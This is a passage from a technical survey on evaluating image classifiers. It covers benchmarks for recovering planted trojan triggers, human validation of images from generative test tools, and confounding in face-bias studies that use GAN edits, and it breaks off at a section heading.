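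Half of the patch and style trojans work only on one source class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan", but it should have no effect on a bus. To teach the network this condition, the researchers also added the star to images of other classes without changing their labels. The bee and the traffic light were the same kind of combination.

The network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the trojans. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that patch triggers changed the network's answer to the target on 92% to 98% of source images, style triggers on 82% to 100%, and natural-feature triggers on 31% to 43%. The 2023 study gives higher rates for the natural features, above 50% for all but one. In either case, researchers have measured something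 close to E_nat before the search begins.

### Nine methods and twelve triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues compared nine ways of finding the triggers. Two use BigGAN. One is the patch search described earlier, and the other retrains the generator so that it can produce any number of misleading patches. Three others are SNAFUE, Brown and colleagues' pixel patches, and TABOR, which reconstructs small triggers. The remaining four are versions of feature visualisation, which optimises a picture to activate either the target class or a neuron inside the network.

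Each method made 100 pictures per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten with the best loss. They showed these to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning, and random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Different people answered the questions for each method, so nobody could learn a trigger from one method's pictures and recognise it in another's.

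With the best method, people identified the trigger 49% of the time. The most successful methods included both BigGAN methods, SNAFUE and one version of feature visualisation. TABOR and two other versions of feature visualisation showed no convincing success, and no method generally helped people recognise the styles. Results also varied between triggers in ways Casper and colleagues found hard to predict. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did better than those who saw pictures from only one, but they also had more pictures to look at.

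One likely reason for these differences is that each method has its own prior, a built-in tendency to produce certain kinds of picture. BigGAN tends to draw ImageNet-like objects, SNAFUE can only return pictures from its collection, and a search that changes pixels directly can produce patterns unlike any object. All nine methods searched the same network for the same triggers, so any differences between their pictures for "cicada" must come from the methods. Forks that appear under several methods are therefore better evidence than forks that appear under only one method, for much the same reason that a generator swap is useful.

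### The 2024 competition

In September 2023, the researchers invited others to beat the 49% record and to name four more natural-feature triggers, which they had planted in the same network and kept secret. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the results.

| Entry | Approach | Place in the surveys | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Retrains BigGAN to produce patches | First, with a new record | 4 of 4 |
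| FEUD | Turns a rough patch into a realistic picture with a diffusion model | Second | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Tests words instead of drawing pictures | Third | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Changes pixels directly, with few constraints | Fourth | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE, entered by Nguyen | Searches a collection of photographs | Not entered | 1 of 4 |

The secret triggers were a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag". They worked on only 18% to 40% of images, but four of the five entries found the weakest trigger, the chair. The entrants had no list of options to choose from. These results are probably stronger evidence that such methods can find an unknown association than the surveys are, although the entrants were specialists who could use any method.

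They also had help that someone looking for an ordinary shortcut would lack. Both entries that named all four triggers compared the trojaned network with one that had no trojans. TextCAVs starts with a list of words and uses CLIP to convert each word c into a direction in the target network's activations. It then measures how strongly a small step in that direction would raise the score for class t. If s(c, t) is this sensitivity, the method ranks the words by

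D(c, t) = s_trojaned(c, t) − s_clean(c, t)

and the planted trigger should come out near the top. An ordinary shortcut would behave differently. If ImageNet's photographs had taught both networks to associate grass with cows, the difference would be close to zero, just as a shared shortcut cancels out in *DiG-IN*. Nobody has a copy of ImageNet's lessons with just the shortcuts taken out.

RFLA-Gen2's guesses show how a generator's prior can affect the name given to a finding. Its guesses included "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" for planted triggers that were a spoon and a potted plant. Both names correspond to ImageNet classes, which BigGAN had learned to generate. The organisers reasonably accepted them, although "wooden spoon" is more specific than "spoon". The entry also found the carrot, which has no ImageNet class, so the prior was not an absolute limit.

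Prototype Generation aims to use as weak a prior as possible. It argues that a strong prior makes features easier to recognise but can also produce artifacts that look sensible and misrepresent what the network has learned. The method came last in the surveys, which is consistent with the claim that a strong prior makes features easier to recognise. The researchers also found that maximising the score for a class tended to bring out its ordinary features and hide the trojan. They changed the objective to counter this, but the problem was still visible in their pictures.

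### FEUD: from a rough pattern to a realistic object

FEUD, short for Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion, adds a strong prior on purpose. It has three stages.

1. A search optimises the pixels of a patch until the network gives the target answer. It penalises patches that resemble the target class and favours smooth patches with high contrast.
2. A captioning program describes the patch in a sentence.
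3. A diffusion model receives the patch and the sentence and turns them into a realistic picture.

Moore and Shriver, who wrote the program, used CLIP Interrogator for the captions and a diffusion model called OpenJourney for the final pictures. They expected the diffusion model to pick up the relevant features of the patch and redraw them in a form people could recognise. The classifier is used only in the first stage, so nothing in the last two stages corrects a wrong caption.

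*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, gives the results for each trigger. The captions below are shortened, and the third column shows how often the planted trigger changes the network's answer.

| Trigger and target | Kind | Trigger works | FEUD's caption | People who chose the trigger |
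|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley, "bullfrog" | Patch | 95.8% | Yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Clownfish, "albatross" | Patch | 93.3% | Clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Green star, "orangutan" | Patch | 98.0% | Green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Strawberry, "goose" | Patch | 92.0% | Fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Jaguar, "vizsla" | Style | 98.1% | Dog in the grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant skin, "ice cream" | Style | 100% | Plate of food with a banana | 5% |
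| Jellybeans, "ruler" | Style | 96.0% | Dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Wood grain, "capuchin" | Style | 82.0% | Birds on a tree branch | 5% |
| Fork, "cicada" | Natural | 30.8% | Fork on a plate | 85% |
| Apple, "bucket" | Natural | 38.7% | Hands holding a blue and green object | 3% |
| Sandwich, "cellphone" | Natural | 37.2% | Hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Donut, "spoonbill" | Natural | 42.8% | Three donuts in a bag on a table | 76% |

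Using FEUD, people chose the correct trigger about 45% of the time on average. The rate was 59% for patches, 63% for natural features and 12.5% for styles, and the rate for styles is exactly what guessing would give. FEUD was designed mainly for patches, and a style that covers the whole picture may not fit into one. Stronger triggers were not easier to find. People almost never chose elephant skin, which works every time, but 85% chose the fork, which works less than a third of the time.

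For the clownfish, the fork and the donuts, the caption already includes the trigger's name. The program wrote the caption before the diffusion model generated any images, so these objects cannot have originated in the diffusion model. The first stage must have left a recognisable trace of the trigger in the patch.

The role of the plate is less certain. No one deliberately planted an association between plates and "cicada", but many of the relabelled photographs of forks probably showed plates too. The network may have learned to treat a plate as a sign of "cicada", or the captioner may have added the plate because forks usually lie on one. The survey could not separate these possibilities, since a person who saw a fork on a plate only had to choose "fork". Testing the network on images of plates without forks would separate them.

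Several captions for the other triggers describe the target or something close to it. For "vizsla", a breed of dog, FEUD described a dog in the grass. For "ice cream" it described food with a banana, and for "capuchin", a monkey that lives in trees, it described birds on a branch. The search may have drifted towards the target class despite the penalty. The captioner, which has to produce a description whatever it receives, then supplied an ordinary scene, and the diffusion model drew it. Casper, Yun and colleagues judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the competition, but a realistic picture of a dog is of little use for finding out that a network responds to jaguar spots.

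Some pictures seem to have led people away from the trigger. If 100 people guessed at random among eight options, the chance that three or fewer would choose the apple would be about 1 in 1,000. The chance that five or fewer would choose the trigger, as happened with wood grain and elephant skin, would be about 1 in 100. People evidently saw something in these pictures that looked more like a wrong option.

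The green star result is puzzling because the caption is right but only 45% of respondents chose it. Perhaps the diffusion model lost the star while redrawing the patch, or perhaps the alternatives looked too similar. Surveying people separately on the rough patch and the finished picture would show what the diffusion model contributed. A simpler check, which needs no survey, is to paste both versions into the same photographs and compare the target scores. If the rough patch scored 0.90 and the realistic dog 0.01 (invented figures), the last two stages would have replaced the feature that produced the high score.

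### Misses and false discoveries

When only 3% of people identify the apple, the search has missed a real association. The surveys measure such misses well. A search can also make a false discovery by suggesting an association that the network does not have. The surveys give much less information about these errors, because every question included a correct answer and nobody could choose "none of these".

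Both rates matter to someone who wants to know whether to believe a finding. Let b be the share of candidate associations that are real, s the chance that a search leads people to a real one, and φ the chance that it leads them to one that is not real. The probability that a reported association is real is then

s b / (s b + φ (1 − b))

If b is 0.1 and we use the benchmark's 0.49 as a rough value for s, a reported association is real about 52% of the time when φ is 0.05, but only about 12% of the time when φ is 0.40. The same benchmark score is compatible with either value of φ.

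The competition's secret triggers give a first impression of what false discoveries might look like. The five entries made 20 guesses, of which 15 were right. The guesses counted as wrong were a basket and a barrel for "drum", a white dog for "coho salmon", and a Christmas tree and boxing gloves for "punching bag". But a guess can miss the planted trigger and still be true of the network. The organisers had planted a potted plant for "punching bag", but photographs of punching bags often include boxing gloves, and the network may well have learned to use them too. Adding boxing gloves to photographs would show whether it had.

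Planting a trojan can create other, unintended associations. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes an attack that constructs alternative triggers for networks with a planted one. On eight such networks from the TrojAI programme, the best of four alternative triggers succeeded every time. *TABOR* (2019) reports that its method reconstructed some triggers that caused misclassification but could not be the planted one, because they were in the wrong part of the image. It treats them as "naturally existing" trojans. Most were scattered or very large, but some were as compact as a planted trigger and could not be distinguished from one by appearance alone.

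For these reasons, counting false discoveries fairly requires a test of each discovery as well as a list of planted triggers. It also requires clean networks, in which a search should find little. Reese and colleagues report that clean networks in the TrojAI programme often had "natural vulnerabilities" that set off the trojan detectors, and that false positives were a persistent problem. These detectors only had to detect whether a network contained a trojan, so a search that must also identify the trigger can go wrong in more ways.

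Some later studies include clean networks. *DISTIL* (2025) reconstructs triggers without the training data, and the patterns it produced from clean networks lacked coherent structure and hardly transferred. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* reports that its attack did not work on clean ImageNet classifiers, and that two clean TrojAI networks still classified more than half of the test images correctly with the constructed triggers in place. Both results suggest that a search finds less in a clean network. But neither study asked people to name what they saw. A careful person would hesitate to name an incoherent pattern, but FEUD's last two stages could turn the same pattern into an image of a dog. Running FEUD on a clean copy of the ResNet-50, with the same 12 targets and a "none of these" option, would measure how often that happens.

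The benchmark that Li and colleagues built for their agent is much larger, with 130 models and 18 kinds of attribute, but all of the models have a planted reliance. Each model combines an object detector with an attribute detector. If the object is present but the attribute is not, the model multiplies the object's score by a fixed factor, which sets the strength of the reliance. The benchmark can therefore be used to test how weak an association can be before the agent misses it, but not what the agent would report about a model without a planted reliance. The agent stops when a description predicts the scores well enough, and after ten rounds it returns its best description even if none meets that standard. It would therefore still give an answer for such a model, though with a poor score.

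### Planted links and ordinary shortcuts

Casper, Li and colleagues acknowledge that planted associations tend to be strong. A rough calculation shows why, assuming they retrained the network on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. One image in 3,000 is then about 430 images. A class originally has about 1,300 images, so roughly a quarter of the images labelled "bullfrog" would contain a smiley face, and almost every smiley face would carry that label. For natural features, with one image in 1,500, about 40% of "cicada" images would show a fork. Few accidental features are likely to be so common in one class and so rare in the others.

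The effects on the finished network differ less than this suggests. The natural-feature triggers, including the secret ones, change the answer on 18% to 43% of images. This range overlaps with the effects Wiles and colleagues measured on photographs, such as the rise of about 16 percentage points for jeeps in snow. People and entrants recovered many of these triggers, so strength alone doesn't explain the successes. But an ordinary shortcut usually involves things that belong together, such as snow and snowploughs, and a search has to separate the shortcut from the real features of the class. A fork stands out among pictures of cicadas because it is unrelated to them. In the same programme, Reese and colleagues tried trojan detectors on language models with weaker planted behaviours, and the detectors' performance ranged from almost unchanged to no better than chance.

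The list of options also makes the task easier because people who don't recognise the trigger can guess. If a share k of people recognise it and the rest guess, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/8. A score of 49% then corresponds to k = 42%, and FEUD's 45% to 37%. Even these estimates may be too high, because people can choose an option that merely looks less wrong than the others. Casper and colleagues suspect that this happened with TABOR, whose pictures were essentially noise but sometimes resembled the right option more than the wrong ones. A person who examines an unfamiliar classifier has to think of the object without a list. The contrast between the two tasks is large for SNAFUE, which was among the best methods in the surveys but led to only one of the four secret triggers, although one entrant with four targets is a very small sample.

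SNAFUE may also have had an advantage in the surveys. In the paper that introduced it, Casper and colleagues list "four trojan triggers" among the candidate pictures. They give a total of 265,457 pictures, but the listed sources add up to 245,453 without the triggers and 245,457 with them, so the total probably includes the triggers and contains a misprint. If the same collection was used for the benchmark, SNAFUE could have returned the planted patches themselves. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut couldn't count on having its trigger among the candidates.

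The advantage was probably small. In a separate run with the four patch triggers among the candidates, SNAFUE placed the actual trigger in its final ten for only two of them, even though all four work on more than 90% of source images. One possible reason is the filter SNAFUE uses to avoid trivial discoveries, which removes pictures that the network might label as the target. A smiley face in any picture makes this network label it "bullfrog", so the filter may well have removed the smiley face. It would be less likely to remove the green star, which works only on wallets. Casper and colleagues don't report which two triggers SNAFUE found, but running it again without the filter would show whether the filter caused the misses.

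## Generated images that no longer show the intended class

In most searches that generate a whole picture, researchers treat the class they asked the generator to draw as the correct label. The picture may show something else, as with the ambulances that turned into yellow cabs. Patch attacks mostly avoid this problem because the photograph under the patch still shows its original subject, such as a bee.

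Software engineers who test classifiers with generated images have asked hundreds of people what the images show. The answers often confirmed fewer than half of the reported classifier failures.

### Valid images and preserved labels

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. For a classifier of handwritten digits, any readable digit is valid and a scribble is not. A valid image need not be realistic, since people may still recognise a dog in an obviously altered picture. Label preservation is stricter because it requires the image to still show the class that the search started from.

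*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola et al., 2024) shows three generated images of digits that a classifier got "wrong". One is a readable 9, as intended, so the classifier did make a mistake. Another is a readable digit, but not the intended one. The last doesn't look like a digit, so none of the ten possible answers would be right.

If a 5 has turned into a 6, a classifier's mistake on the 6 wouldn't show how it handles fives. Even a valid image that keeps its label may have changed in ways the researcher didn't intend.

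### Five test generators judged by people

Riccio and Tonella compared five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of existing images. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing and moves the points that control its curves. Sinvad changes the latent of a VAE, or of BigGAN for larger images. Feature Perturbations changes activations in the early layers of a GAN, much as the patch search by Casper and colleagues did.

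The tools started with a 5 or a pizza and searched for a version that the classifier labelled as something else. Each tool produced 100 misclassified handwritten digits and 100 misclassified house numbers in the style of street photographs. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified pizzas; DeepJanus did not because there was no good vector model of a pizza. Two of 220 people judged each image, and the researchers excluded images on which the two disagreed. The table gives the share of images that were valid, then the share of valid images that kept their intended label.

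| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| DeepJanus | Vector drawing | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |
| Sinvad | VAE or BigGAN latent | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | GAN activations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |

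Sinvad and Feature Perturbations nearly always produced readable handwritten digits, but more than 40% of these were no longer fives. The results were worse for house numbers. The judges agreed on the validity of 74 of Sinvad's 100 images and accepted 67 of them as valid. Of those 67, 9% still showed a 5, so about six of the 100 reported failures were confirmed errors.

The 50% for DLFuzz is odd because it adds only slight noise. The original house numbers are small, blurry and sometimes surrounded by other digits, so people may have misread some of them even before DLFuzz changed anything. Riccio and Tonella didn't survey people on the unaltered pictures, so we don't know how much of the label loss came from the tools.

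The pizza images show that the search method matters as well as the generator. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations both used BigGAN, but people accepted all 20 images from Feature Perturbations and only six of the ten Sinvad images on which they agreed (p ≈ 0.008). Riccio and Tonella suggest this is probably because Feature Perturbations keeps the network's activations within the range seen in training, whereas Sinvad has no such limit.

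### Automatic checkers that accept what generators produce

Asking people is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validity checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a VAE trained on the classifier's training images and reject any picture that the VAE can't rebuild accurately. Their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time on average. Accepting every picture would have scored about 88% on the same average, because most of the pictures were valid.

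The checkers were least useful for pictures made by VAEs and GANs. People judged 26 pictures from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations invalid, and both checkers accepted all 26. The VAE in a checker learns low-level features such as edges and textures. A generator trained on similar photographs produces the same features, so the checker can rebuild a picture with familiar parts even if the whole makes no sense to a person. Neither checker tests whether the label has changed.

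They can also be too strict. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 handwritten digits from DLFuzz that people found valid, apparently because noise had made the plain black background slightly uneven. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021), which introduced this method of checking, reported that on average 42% of the images from three test generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, were invalid. DAIV's strictness casts doubt on that result, because people would probably have accepted many of those images.

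### Why a better classifier has more doubtful failures

An earlier study, *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020), ran DeepJanus on two versions of a digit classifier with the same design and training images. One version was 99.11% accurate and the other 84.34%. People looked at 90 failures of each and couldn't correctly identify the digit in 21 of the better classifier's failures, compared with 8 of the weaker one's (p = 0.014).

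The same happened with two lane-keeping systems in a driving simulator, where a failure was a road on which the car left its lane. Only 1 of the 142 roads on which the better system failed met American design guidelines for curves, compared with 56 of 229 for the weaker system.

This is partly because DeepJanus distorts a digit until the classifier's answer changes, and a better classifier tolerates more distortion. By the time the classifier fails, people may not be able to read the digit either.

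A simple base-rate effect would produce the same pattern even if nobody searched and the generator just drew pictures at random. Let w be the share of pictures that show the wrong object, and e the classifier's error rate on the correct ones. If a researcher counts every wrong drawing as a failure, the share of reported failures that are really the generator's mistakes is

w / (w + (1 − w) e)

Wiles and colleagues' check of Imagen's pictures gives w = 1.45%. In 10,000 pictures, the generator would then draw the wrong object 145 times.

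| Classifier's error rate on correct pictures | Real errors | Wrong drawings | Wrong drawings as a share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 493 | 145 | 23% |
| 0.5% | 49 | 145 | 75% |

The generator is equally reliable in both rows, but its errors account for most of the better classifier's reported failures. Their true share would be somewhat lower if the classifier sometimes gave the requested label to an image that doesn't show the requested class, because that image would be counted as correct.

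Checking a random sample of images can therefore be misleadingly reassuring, because invalid images can be much more common among those the classifier gets wrong. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that uses a diffusion model to make new versions of test images. In a random sample of 300, people found that 299 had kept their label. Among the images that a ResNet-18 misclassified, they judged only 82.7% valid.

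In *RBT4DNN* (2025), which generates tests from written requirements, the researchers independently judged random samples from each of their generators. This check estimates w, but to learn how many reported failures are real, researchers have to look at the failures themselves.

### One search with three kinds of generator

Riccio and Tonella's tools differed in both the generator and the search, which makes it hard to attribute the results to either. Maryam and colleagues used the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. All three attacked the same classifier for each task, and people checked the results.

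The search starts with a latent whose picture the classifier gets right and makes 25 slightly different copies. It gives every picture the value

F(x) = f_expected(x) − max f_other(x)

where f_expected is the score for the intended class and max f_other is the highest score for any other class. A negative value means that the classifier has changed its answer, and the search stops. Otherwise it keeps the ten latents with the lowest values, combines parts of them and adds random noise:

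z′ = z + δε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution.

If the best value hasn't improved since the last round, the search doubles the step size δ. It keeps each latent within the range observed for that generator and stops after at most 250 rounds.

The researchers tried 100 starting latents for each generator and task, with a small and a large initial step. In total, 364 people judged the misclassified pictures, with two people judging each one. The table shows the results for the large step. Each cell gives the number of misclassified pictures, then how many of those were valid, then how many of the valid ones kept their label.

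| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| House numbers | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| Pizzas | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

Only 363 of the 1,104 misclassified pictures (33%) were valid and kept their label. A picture counted as valid only if both judges accepted it, so some of the others are unclear cases rather than definite generator mistakes.

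For house numbers, the diffusion model had the most failures, 95, but only four were confirmed to show the intended class, the fewest of any generator. It did much better on photographs, where 86% of its misclassified pizza images still showed pizza, compared with 44% of the GAN's. No generator was the most reliable for every task, so a researcher can't assume that a newer model makes it unnecessary to check the images.

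The step size also affected the ranking of the generators. With the small step, the diffusion model had 15 confirmed failures on house numbers, the VAE seven and the GAN five. Maryam and colleagues found no clear sign that larger steps made the pictures worse overall, except for the diffusion model's house numbers, where the share of valid pictures fell from 39% to 23% and the share of valid pictures that kept their label fell from 58% to 18%.

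Several differences remain between the generators:

- **Starting points.** The VAE started with real test images, which it encoded as latents. The GAN and the diffusion model started with random latents and a class label or prompt. The VAE received no label during the search, so only its closeness to the original image helped it keep the class.
- **Usable starts.** The classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears to begin with. The VAE's good results on teddy bears therefore come from a small and unusually clear group of pictures.
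- **Training.** The researchers trained VAEs and GANs for the task, but Stable Diffusion had already learned from other images. They fine-tuned it briefly on each dataset, and for the larger photographs only on teddy bears and pizzas.
- **Guidance.** This setting controls how closely a diffusion model follows its prompt. It was 3.5 for the starting pictures but 1.4 during the search. Some pictures may have lost their class because of the weaker guidance, not because the search changed the latent. Regenerating the starting pictures at 1.4, with no other change, would measure this.

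The comparison therefore shows how much results can vary between complete set-ups, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the generator's architecture.

A single setting may matter even within one generator. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, varied truncation in a GAN, which moves each latent w towards the average latent w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

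A lower ψ gives more typical but less varied pictures. Without truncation (ψ = 1), people accepted 11 of 25 handwritten digits on which the classifier had changed its answer. At ψ = 0.6 they accepted 20 (p ≈ 0.02), but this was the best of five truncation levels, so that p-value overstates the evidence. For small photographs the count rose from 13 to 17 of 25, which could easily be chance.

### Keeping the label by changing less

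*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool, HyNeA, that steers a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient and penalises differences from the original picture. The paper tests HyNeA on three ImageNet classifiers and compares it with Mimicry, which mixes latents in a GAN, and GIFTbench, which evolves the latents of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5.

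| Tool | Pictures that changed the classifier's answer | Judgements that the label was kept |
|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 79% |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 46% |
| Mimicry | 82% to 95% | 29% |

The survey had only 20 usable responses, and GIFTbench contributed only four pictures because it could generate only two of the classes. Agreement between the judges was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the differences in label preservation are large, and counting changed answers would not have revealed the one between HyNeA and GIFTbench at all.

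HyNeA's higher score doesn't mean that its images reveal more about the classifier's shortcuts. The surest way to preserve an image's label is to change the image very little, as DLFuzz does with handwritten digits. But an image misclassified because of noise that people don't notice would also pass any survey about its label. The survey can therefore confirm that the classifier made an error without identifying the feature that caused it.

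### Vision-language models as judges

Some researchers now ask a vision-language model what a generated picture shows. How well this works depends on the model and the question. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four such models with expert labels on 2,400 outputs from image generators. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. The best model scored 0.81 and the worst 0.47.

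*GenOlympiad* (2026), a test of image generators, combines a vision-language model's answers with a fixed scoring program. Its pass or fail decisions matched people's in 348 of 365 cases (95.3%). But on 117 questions that required finding specific evidence in the picture, the model's answers when asked directly matched people's only 68.4% of the time.

That difference would matter a great deal for the better classifier in the base-rate example, which had 49 real errors and 145 wrong drawings. If a judge sorted both kinds correctly 95.3% of the time, filtering would leave about 47 real errors and 7 wrong drawings, so the generator would account for 13% of the remaining failures. With 68.4% accuracy, filtering would leave about 34 real errors and 46 wrong drawings, and the generator's share would be 58%. These questions were not about ImageNet classes, so the figures only illustrate how accurate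 a judge has to be.

The calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. But the judge may make the same mistakes as the classifier, just as the vision-language models in *DASH* shared some of their errors. If both label a fly on a flower as a bee, the judge will reject the picture as a generator mistake and discard a real classifier error. Researchers who use a judge should therefore have people check some of the pictures it rejects and some that it accepts.

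*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes a way to divide this work between people and a simple classifier. The classifier compares each altered image with the original, using standard measures of image similarity, and accepts or rejects it when confident enough. People judge images as needed to reach the required confidence, and the classifier learns from their answers. This saves people effort on clear cases, but they may never see an image that the classifier confidently misjudges.

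## Edits to faces, medical images and backgrounds that change more than one attribute

Entanglement can mislead a researcher even when everyone agrees on what an edited picture shows. For example, a GAN that darkens a woman's skin may also shorten her hair, and the researcher may then attribute an effect of the shorter hair to her skin tone.

### How a second attribute changes the result

In this invented example, a researcher tests a gender classifier on 100 generated pictures of light-skinned women, then uses the GAN to darken the skin in each one and tests it again. The classifier labels 14 of the original pictures and 24 of the edited ones "male", an increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate. The edit also gave many of the women shorter hair, so the researcher sorts the same pictures by hair length to check whether darker skin caused the increase.

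| Hair | Original, light skin | Edited, dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 8 errors in 80 (10%) | 3 errors in 30 (10%) |
| Short | 6 errors in 20 (30%) | 21 errors in 70 (30%) |
| All | 14 errors in 100 | 24 errors in 100 |

Among women with the same hair length, skin tone makes no difference. If the effects of skin and hair simply add up, then

measured effect = effect of skin tone + (change in the share with short hair) × (effect of short hair)

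which here is 0 + 0.5 × 20, or 10 points. Hair accounts for all of it.

The researcher could work this out only because someone had recorded hair length and the GAN had left 30 of the edited women with long hair. If every original woman had had long hair and every edited one short hair, no calculation could have separated the effect of hair from the effect of skin.

### Matched sets of generated faces

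*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of gender classifiers that measures these unintended changes. It responds to a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested three commercial systems on photographs of members of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. The systems made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s, each on a different public collection of faces, and found the same pattern on a copy of the parliamentary photographs.

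They then tested both classifiers on faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN that other researchers had trained on Flickr photographs without using either classifier. The method has four steps.

1. StyleGAN2 generates 5,000 random faces, and people rate each one for skin colour, hair length, age, perceived gender and other attributes. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided using a classifier for these ratings because its biases would leak into the method.
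2. For each attribute j, a linear model finds the direction n_j in the latent along which the ratings change most.
3. These directions overlap. Moving along the one for shorter hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers therefore replaced each n_j with a direction v_j at right angles to all the others, so that v_j · n_k = 0 for every other attribute k.
4. From each of 1,000 random starting points, the generator makes eight faces that cover every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

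The third step keeps the linear models' predictions for the other attributes constant. The pictures can still change in ways that a linear model misses, or in attributes that nobody rated, so people also rated all 8,000 faces in the matched sets. Each picture received 40 ratings, five for each of eight attributes, including how fake it looked.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also used the ratings as the correct labels. In one set, the generator was supposed to produce a woman but raters saw a man, so the correct label was "male". The researchers removed faces that looked fake, faces with ambiguous attributes, and children, which left 5,335 faces. These removals must have affected at least 334 of the 1,000 sets, and probably many more, so the results depend on statistical adjustment as well as on matching.

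The adjustment was a logistic regression,

log(p / (1 − p)) = β_0 + β_1 x_1 + … + β_17 x_17

where p is the probability that the classifier makes an error and each x_j is 1 if the face has a certain attribute and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β_j measures how much that attribute changes the log-odds of an error when the other recorded attributes stay the same. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects. Skin colour had almost none.

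### Why the photographs and the generated faces disagree

The parliamentary photographs are also confounded, because they include almost no light-skinned women with short hair and few men with long hair. In the generated faces, both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the photographs made a bias related to hair length look like a bias related to dark-skinned women. If so, the remedy would be to add short-haired women and long-haired men of all skin colours to the training data, rather than only more dark-skinned women.

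Both methods used the same two ResNet-50s, so a difference between classifiers can't explain why their results differ. Women were misclassified more often than men under both methods, so a generator artifact is unlikely to explain that result.

The finding about skin colour is harder to judge, because entanglement can hide an effect as well as create one. After collecting the ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that their method tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression couldn't adjust for them. As an invented example, suppose darker skin raises the error rate on women by 8 percentage points, earrings lower it by 10, and the generator adds earrings to 60% of the dark-skinned women and none of the light-skinned ones. The measured effect of skin colour would then be 8 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

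The generator also often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues think this is a likely reason why long-haired men did not have a higher error rate. But people had rated facial hair, so the regression could at least take it into account.

The generator may also depict dark-skinned people less well, because its training photographs were mostly of white people. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they can't tell which faces it is unable to produce. Darkening a generated face changes its skin colour, but real light-skinned and dark-skinned people may also differ in facial features, makeup and how cameras expose their skin. A classifier could do well on the darkened faces and still fail on photographs of dark-skinned women because of one of these other differences.

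Photographs also show a system's overall error rate for each group, which matched faces don't. If the system misclassifies dark-skinned women more often because more of them have short hair, the errors still affect those women. Someone deciding whether to use the system needs to know that error rate, and an engineer trying to reduce it needs to know the cause.

Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that their measurements describe the classifier regardless of which population it is used on. This would be true if each attribute had the same effect on every face, but they also found that the effect of gender varied with age. The average effect of gender would therefore differ in a population with a different mix of ages.

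The generated faces are good evidence that hair length could explain much of the difference in the photographs, but weaker evidence that skin colour has no effect. Photographs of light- and dark-skinned women with the same range of hair lengths would test both claims without a generator. Researchers could also edit the skin colour in photographs of real people, as an earlier study did, although extending that method to attributes such as hair proved too much work.

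Face recognition is harder to test with generated faces, because a system has to decide whether two pictures show the same person, but a generated face belongs to no real person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) also uses generated faces for this task, and verifies the test set with human judgements.

### Skin-cancer classifiers that help train the generator

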